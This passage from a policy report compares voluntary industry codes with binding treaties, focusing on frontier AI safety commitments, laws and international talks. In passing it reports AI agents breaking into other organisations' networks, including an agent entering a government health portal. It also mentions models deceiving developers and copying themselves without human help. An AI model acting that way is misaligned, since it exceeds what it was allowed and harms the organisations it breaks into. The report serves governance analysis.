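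The last promise leaves companies free to help one government attack another. The Accord has no inspectors or penalties, although signatories promised to report publicly on their progress. By June 2018 it had 45 signatories, including Facebook but not Apple, Amazon or Google, according to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*. A year later it had 110. Gorwa and Peez found that information security firms were the largest group, at 38, and that 40 companies had publicised their decision to join. They argue that many of the smaller firms wanted to look like global players alongside Microsoft. The Accord made it easier for companies to cooperate, but there is little evidence that it has prevented any attacks by governments.

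Microsoft meanwhile adjusted its aims. The list of posts in its *Digital Geneva Convention* shows that by December 2017 it was presenting voluntary norms as a step towards its convention. According to Microsoft's account of its diplomacy, Smith later said that industry and civil society should have "a voice, not a vote" when states make decisions. Others still support a treaty. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research organisation, emphasises duties to strengthen cybersecurity, partly because governments may resist binding prohibitions.

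The United Nations made its cyber talks permanent in 2026 through a new forum called the Global Mechanism. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the forum held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July and scheduled meetings of its thematic groups for 7–11 December. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the session, reports that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements. The United States had resisted a separate group on international law when governments designed the forum in 2025, because it feared that Russia would use the group to propose a treaty.

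The eleven norms remain voluntary. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* notes that the forum has inherited the old division over binding rules and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

### Business and human rights

The longest-running of the current UN talks are about a treaty that would cover companies in every industry. In 2011 the Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are voluntary for companies. Ecuador and South Africa wanted binding rules, and in June 2014 they persuaded the Council to open treaty negotiations. The vote was 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions. The United States and the European Union's members on the Council voted against, and many business groups preferred the Principles. The negotiators held their eleventh session in October 2025 and scheduled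 the twelfth for 19–23 October 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Intergovernmental working group sessions*. At a preparatory meeting in May 2026, 35 governments were still discussing the preamble and the definitions in Article 1, and Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* reports that they remained divided.

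### What the cases share and where they differ

| | Infant formula | Private security | Cyberattacks by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct a treaty would limit | Manufacturers | Security companies, through the states that regulate them | Governments |
| Industry's position | Manufacturers opposed the 1981 code | ICoCA supports the UN talks | Microsoft asked for a treaty |
| Main opponents of binding rules | United States and other industrialised countries | United States, Britain and other Western states | United States and its allies |
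| What one country can do alone | A great deal, through its own law | Regulate companies it hires, hosts or has at home | Improve its defences |
| Position in 2026 | Recommendation, with many national laws | UN draft, legal form undecided | Eleven voluntary norms |

In all these negotiations, including those on business and human rights, the United States opposed binding rules, usually with other rich countries. A majority can adopt a recommendation or open negotiations without these countries, but it can't make them ratify a treaty. A treaty on private security would leave out much of the conduct that prompted it if the companies' main home states and customers refused to join. Partly for this reason, supporters of WHO's infant formula code accepted a non-binding code, which gave governments a text they could copy into their own laws.

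The cases only partly support pre-emption theory. The theory best fits the formula manufacturers' motives, but their code failed to prevent a stronger one. The private security code may have made a treaty seem less urgent. The theory fits cybersecurity poorly, because the company that promoted voluntary commitments most actively also wanted a treaty, and the governments it wanted to bind refused.

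None of the three industries had DuPont's combination of strict rules at home and a profitable substitute to sell. A formula maker selling in India competes there with others bound by the same law, so it gains little from a treaty. Certified security companies have more to gain because they bear costs that uncertified rivals avoid, just as the boiler maker that fits valves does when its competitor does not. This may be one reason their association supports the UN talks.

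How much a country loses by having no treaty also varies. India could protect mothers from formula advertising without waiting for Switzerland, where Nestlé is based. Iraq could withdraw the contractors' immunity, as it did in 2009, but it still needed American courts to try the guards who had returned to the United States. Ukraine could make its power grid harder to attack, but its laws could not stop a foreign government from trying to attack it.

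## What have frontier AI developers promised, and how much of it has become law?

Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made several sets of joint safety promises, and most have also published their own safety rules. None of these commitments is binding under international law. But the European Union and California now require some of what the companies first offered voluntarily, Illinois requires safety audits, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

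### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to make eight commitments. Among other things, they promised to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without its maker's safeguards. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, much as the oil companies had first called CRISTAL an interim scheme.

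No such federal law existed when Donald Trump won the 2024 election. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

The next set of promises was more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China's Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level, although each company set the level for itself.

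Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The frameworks differ in detail but mostly work the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, and tests for it as it develops a model. If the results suggest that the model has that capability, the company applies stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights or filters on its answers, before developing the model further or releasing it.

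Many companies met the Paris deadline. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and takes them as a sign that the industry was serious. But publishing a document is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check, just as a tanker's equipment was easier to check than its discharges.

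### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into detailed criteria and gave a company credit for each criterion that its public disclosures showed it had met. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at about 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

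A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because the company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. The study is strong evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept many of their promises, and weaker evidence about what the companies were doing. It also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior because, as FedScoop pointed out, companies might have done some of the work without them.

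The clearest case of a company withdrawing a promise came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate before a model crossed a capability threshold. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced the pledge with public goals that Anthropic describes as non-binding, according to *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026). The new version also added some duties, including regular risk reports and outside review in high-risk cases.

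Anthropic argued that if one company stops development while others continue, it loses its influence without making the world safer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, agreed with this argument but replied that a company that believes it should be pushing for stronger regulation, and that Anthropic had done less of this than its own argument called for.

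In November 2026, after Anthropic had dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But the company alone decided when to delay and for how long, and no outsider could have held it to either decision.

### The White House accord of September 2026

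The Trump administration also relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An early draft would have made this compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order expressly bars its use to require licences or approval for new models.

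On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures.

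The accord is one page long and describes four layers of control. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates for those layers, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What it involves | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
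| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

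The verbs in the accord are weak. Its central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" and then lists the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that nobody can show that a company has broken a statement about what it believes it should do. Its author, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government, finds the word "will" only in a promise to "meet regularly" to set standards and best practices.

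That reading leaves out a firmer sentence near the end. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signatories as writing that, whether or not the law requires the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is still not a legal duty, but it states what the companies will do as well as what they think.

On legislation, the signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that this stops short of supporting codifying them now. The signatories set no threshold for how dangerous a model may be, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. A company could therefore satisfy all four layers and still release a model that its auditor thought unsafe.

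The December deadlines make the accord more precise, since anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they hardly make it more binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The White House says the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet.

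Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings on standards may also raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. The airlines needed government approval for their 1995 agreements for much the same reason.

### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

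The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence are broader and much vaguer. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on a text. The king presented the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

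The ten principles include prudence at the technological frontier, human responsibility when the stakes are highest, and a fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens. They also call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design". They score low on what Abbott and colleagues call obligation, precision and delegation. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

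According to Infobae, citing the Guardian, one passage in the principles states that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement. Autonomous replication means a model copying itself to other computers and running there without human help. The companies that took part therefore accept that their own promises are not enough for the worst dangers. However, the principles do not commit any government to negotiate.

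### Could consumer law enforce a public promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer that falsely tells customers it has hired an auditor may therefore be breaking the law, even though it has no legal duty to hire one.

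For example, Workado advertised that its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general content. According to Mondaq's *FTC Cracks Down On AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, the FTC proposed an order that forbade Workado to make such claims without reliable evidence and required four annual compliance reports. Workado paid nothing at that stage, and only a later breach of the order could bring a civil penalty, of up to $53,088 per violation.

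Suppose an AI developer tells banks and hospitals that an independent auditor checks all its models, when no auditor has seen any of them. The FTC could bring a complaint and obtain an order. If the company then kept making the claim for a year, and the FTC counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be 365 × $53,088, or about $19.4 million. That would hurt a small company far more than a frontier developer, which might be more concerned about the publicity and the risk of losing customers.

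This method only partly fits the accord. A sentence that starts "we believe" states an opinion, which is hard to prove false. "Committed to doing this" gives the FTC a stronger basis for a case, and the December dates strengthen it further. The promise also has to matter to customers, and a developer's board committee may not have influenced someone who chose a chatbot for everyday writing. A company can also avoid deceiving anyone by openly withdrawing the promise, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

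The Cato Institute, a research organisation that favours free markets, still thinks the accord is more than self-regulation because the FTC could take action. It also worries that officials have too much freedom to punish a company they dislike, because nobody has defined which controls count as "robust" or what penalties the government may impose.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would act. In the autumn of 2026 it was investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). In July it had proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, which Moriarty thought took a fairly aggressive approach to the agency's power over deceptive AI models (*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). But Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI (Duball,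 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The FTC's chairman is also a vice-chair of the task force that negotiated the December dates, so the government would be suing over an arrangement it had helped to make.

Private lawsuits offer another way to enforce the standards. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford explains that a safety practice can spread through voluntary commitments until it becomes the industry's standard of care, and a company that ignores it may then have to pay for the resulting harm. This could apply even to companies that never signed the commitments. But as with airline liability, victims can usually sue only after an accident, and damages help little if the accident is too large for any company to pay for.

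### Which promises are now law?

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its stricter duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules also apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

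A code of practice spells out the duties. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and others. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the Act. The safety and security chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks in requiring signatories to define levels of risk, test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance which safeguards each level requires.

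California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney-general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

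| Promise | European Union | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required by the code; the Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks | Companies must publish one and follow it | New York: similar, from 2027 |
| Outside testing | The code requires independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Act requires testing but not by outsiders | Companies must describe their use of outside assessors but need not have any | Illinois: safety audits |
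| Incident reporting | The Act requires reports without undue delay; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York: 72 hours |
| Security of weights | The Act requires adequate protection; the code adds detail | The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights | New York: similar, from 2027 |

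The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European penalty is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the most California can seek for one violation.

The incident rules have gaps too. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An AI agent that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone might fall outside the definition.

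SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published safety framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable in California once the company includes it in that framework. A state lawyer who brings such a case doesn't have to show that customers relied on the promise, whereas the FTC might have to. But the company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes any major change within 30 days and gives its reasons. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its pause pledge, and it did not prevent the change.

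The European code goes further on this point, since its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic is still a signatory, so in Europe it remains subject to something like the pledge it dropped. However, companies mostly set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Sofi argues that none of these laws specifically addresses the companies' tests for weapons dangers. This seems too strong for Europe, where the code requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office. It is a fairer description of the American laws.

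Outside testing has made the least progress toward becoming law. The companies first promised it in 2023, and three years later it remains largely optional in California and New York. That may change, as Crowell & Moring reports that California adopted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

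Congress could also override the state rules with a federal statute, which is known in American law as pre-emption. In July 2025, as Moriarty recounts, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the administration has kept looking for other ways to block those laws. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, the companies' legal duties in those states would become voluntary promises again.

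### What the companies ask of legislators

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. The proposal appeared in the same week as Trump's order on testing and a bipartisan draft bill from two members of Congress, according to Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that the federal government has tools no company can match, such as classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. OpenAI was asking the government to build on developers' voluntary White House commitments, which it counts among the existing "building blocks" of a safety framework. By September OpenAI had reversed its opposition to California's safety bills, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

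The most detailed corporate proposal came from Anthropic. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, summarises what each would involve:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
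2. **Testing and auditing.** Independent bodies would test models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. **Speed limits.** A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable systems without people in the loop.
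5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further.

Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators and presents its other voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in the principles. Amodei calls this approach a "Race to the Top". He writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He gives no figures, and the claim seems to conflict with the reasons Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pause pledge. Both could be true if competition spreads safety practices that take little time or money and discourages those that take a lot, which would explain why he wants a law for the more demanding ones.

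Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now promises to make the five principles one of his top priorities and to leave states largely free to adopt stronger rules. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

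### Is self-regulation enough?

Trump opposes federal legislation and praises the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The best case for his approach is that legislators don't yet know which rules would work. The Cato Institute likes the accord because companies can change their controls as the technology changes and choose their own auditors without a government licensing scheme. Wildeford adds that trying a practice voluntarily before it is required produces evidence that it is workable. The prior informed consent procedure for chemicals is a good example, though the voluntary version took nine years to become a treaty text. Wildeford doubts there will be that much time for AI.

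Even Cato acknowledges that companies that did not sign the accord, or do not yet exist, have no duty to follow it. Those who want enforcement think the signatories have little or no duty either. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in how the companies compete would reduce the risks. US officials require agreements with foreign investors to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Homeland Security News Wire applies that test to the accord and finds that it leaves all three to others.

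Legislation that follows the companies' text could favor those companies over smaller rivals. AI Central argues that the four layers describe teams and committees that the big developers already have. If Congress copied the layers into law, smaller rivals would have to pay to create these bodies, while the signatories would already comply. Shipowners similarly kept much of what they had won in drafting the Hague Rules when those rules became compulsory. But the accord is weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly demanded that month, so the companies' influence is not the only explanation for its contents. The president's opposition to regulation probably mattered too.

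Others think no set of audits would be enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are wary of approving models case by case. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably measure what a model might do in future, so a company could pass its tests and continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

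This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan, which depends on evaluators being able to recognise an unsafe model. A ban also has a measurement problem, because regulators would have to decide which systems surpass human abilities, ideally before anyone builds them. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That argument also counts against his own speed limits, though less strongly, because an American law that delayed each new model from Anthropic and OpenAI by 60 to 90 days would not slow a developer in China.

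## What are governments doing to make AI safety duties binding between states?

The first treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted it on 17 May 2024. Its members had negotiated the treaty for two years with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention creates duties for governments but few for frontier AI developers. In 2026 governments discussed stronger arrangements at the United Nations, and the United States and China began talks on AI risks, but by December neither effort had produced a treaty on AI safety.

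### The Council of Europe's convention

Each party to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and stop it from undermining democratic institutions such as elections and courts. People must be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system, and to challenge decisions that rely heavily on one. Article 16, the provision closest to the companies' safety frameworks, obliges parties to adopt measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". Parties must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But the convention sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and has no specific rules on stolen model weights.

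Each party must apply the convention's duties to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention places the duty to manage AI risks on states, though sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, describes it as the companies' own.

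If two states ratify the convention, one might pass a law that applies the convention's duties to every AI developer on its territory, while the other declares that it will rely on official guidance. Developers in the second state would have no new legal duties, but that state could argue that it had complied.

Some exemptions matter especially for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company may use a powerful model in its own laboratory for months before releasing it, and a state could claim that the research exemption covers some of that work.

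The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The EU can count towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. Armenia signed on 28 January 2026, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026). Earlier signatories include the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*, which also reports that the European Parliament approved the EU's membership of the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The vote left the final decision to the EU's member governments.

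None of these steps shows that the convention binds anyone yet. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the official count of ratifications, which matters more than the list of signatures. The United States signed under President Biden, but that does not oblige the Trump administration to seek ratification. A state that joins can leave on about three months' notice. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention would score high on obligation once in force, but low on precision and delegation, because parties mainly report to each other and no court enforces it.

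### The September call and the states that stayed out

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint declaration on frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

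The first request is incomplete because, although a company can test its own models, only governments can make testing mandatory for its competitors, and the signatories did not promise to pass such laws.

Counts of the declaration's supporters vary. The list published at launch had 22 signatures from the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Some reports treated the 22 signatures as 22 countries. The declaration stayed open for others to join, and [Re]Group Playbook, a newsletter from the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, later reported more than 30 countries.

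According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the declaration is not binding, creates no agency, and did not have the United States, China, Britain or France among its signatories at launch. Italy and Poland had not signed either. Most of the developers whose models prompted the declaration are American or Chinese, so the signatories could not regulate them in the countries where they are based.

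Its two sponsors differ slightly on what should come next. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico, quotes Stubb as preferring a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but also as saying that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take up the subject, and Britain is about to chair the G20. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI, including its international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal duty, but it may help Norway gain a sponsor with more influence in Washington.

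American opposition is the main obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). At a summit in Shenzhen in November he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. His position leaves room for talks between governments about particular dangers, and he has pursued such talks with China.

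### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first exchange on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI". Neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

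A communication channel between the United States and China could stop an accident from looking like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that if an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. In a similar incident, an OpenAI agent had already got into a government health data portal in Australia, an American ally.

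In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the US and China would each first need a domestic system that requires big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and assign technical staff to the work. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is likely to trigger an alert. California's law may not require companies to report such a case if nobody is hurt, so the US might depend partly on companies volunteering the information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, expects the two sides to focus on incidents with serious physical or economic effects, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

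The trigger in the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents was easier to define than one for AI incidents, because it depends on whether radioactive material may cross a border. Other countries could also detect the fallout with their own instruments, as workers at a Swedish plant did after Chernobyl. If a hospital goes offline, its government may not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose agent it was.

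Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him more narrowly as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi spoke more generally about cooperating to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

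States can bind themselves without a written text if they intend to. The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty covers only written agreements, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of unwritten ones. But there is little sign that either Trump or Xi intended their agreement on military AI to create a legal duty. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a much clearer point, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

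The next round of the official dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. Both sides confirmed 27 November for that round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The report was published during the preparations, so it is not evidence that the talks took place or settled anything. Expectations were modest. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

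### The United Nations and the Geneva summit

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all UN members, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. By September 2026 the panel had published its first thematic brief, according to elbalad.news' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The panel could give negotiators an account of AI's dangers that does not come from one side of the negotiations.

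China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). It is also continuing its talks with the United States. Many developing countries want to discuss access to AI first. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on an earlier UN agreement on digital cooperation, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some of them suspected that "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. They feared another version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep weapons that everyone else gives up. Dwan sees a very recent increase in agreement on the need to manage risks.

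UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are a discouraging precedent. A UN human rights investigator raised the subject in 2013, and governments began discussing it in 2014 under an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. They still have not reached a binding agreement.

Switzerland is due to host the next international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Earlier summits produced declarations and company promises, including the Seoul commitments of 2024. The Geneva committee's first conference, in 1863, could only make recommendations. States adopted the Geneva Convention a year later because Switzerland had invited delegates with authority to sign. Unless governments agree beforehand on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the 2027 summit could at most make recommendations, as the 1863 conference did.

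### Five ways to bind states

Almost two-thirds of leaders at the General Assembly in September mentioned AI, according to an internal UN report that [Re]Group Playbook cites. Their proposals ranged from a UN convention (Türkiye) and a framework convention (Singapore) to "global principles" (Britain). Most proposals from governments, companies and researchers fit one of five designs or combine several.

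| Design | What states would have to do | Company practices it would make compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Accept general duties, report on them and negotiate detailed protocols later | Few at first; a protocol could add safety frameworks and incident reports |
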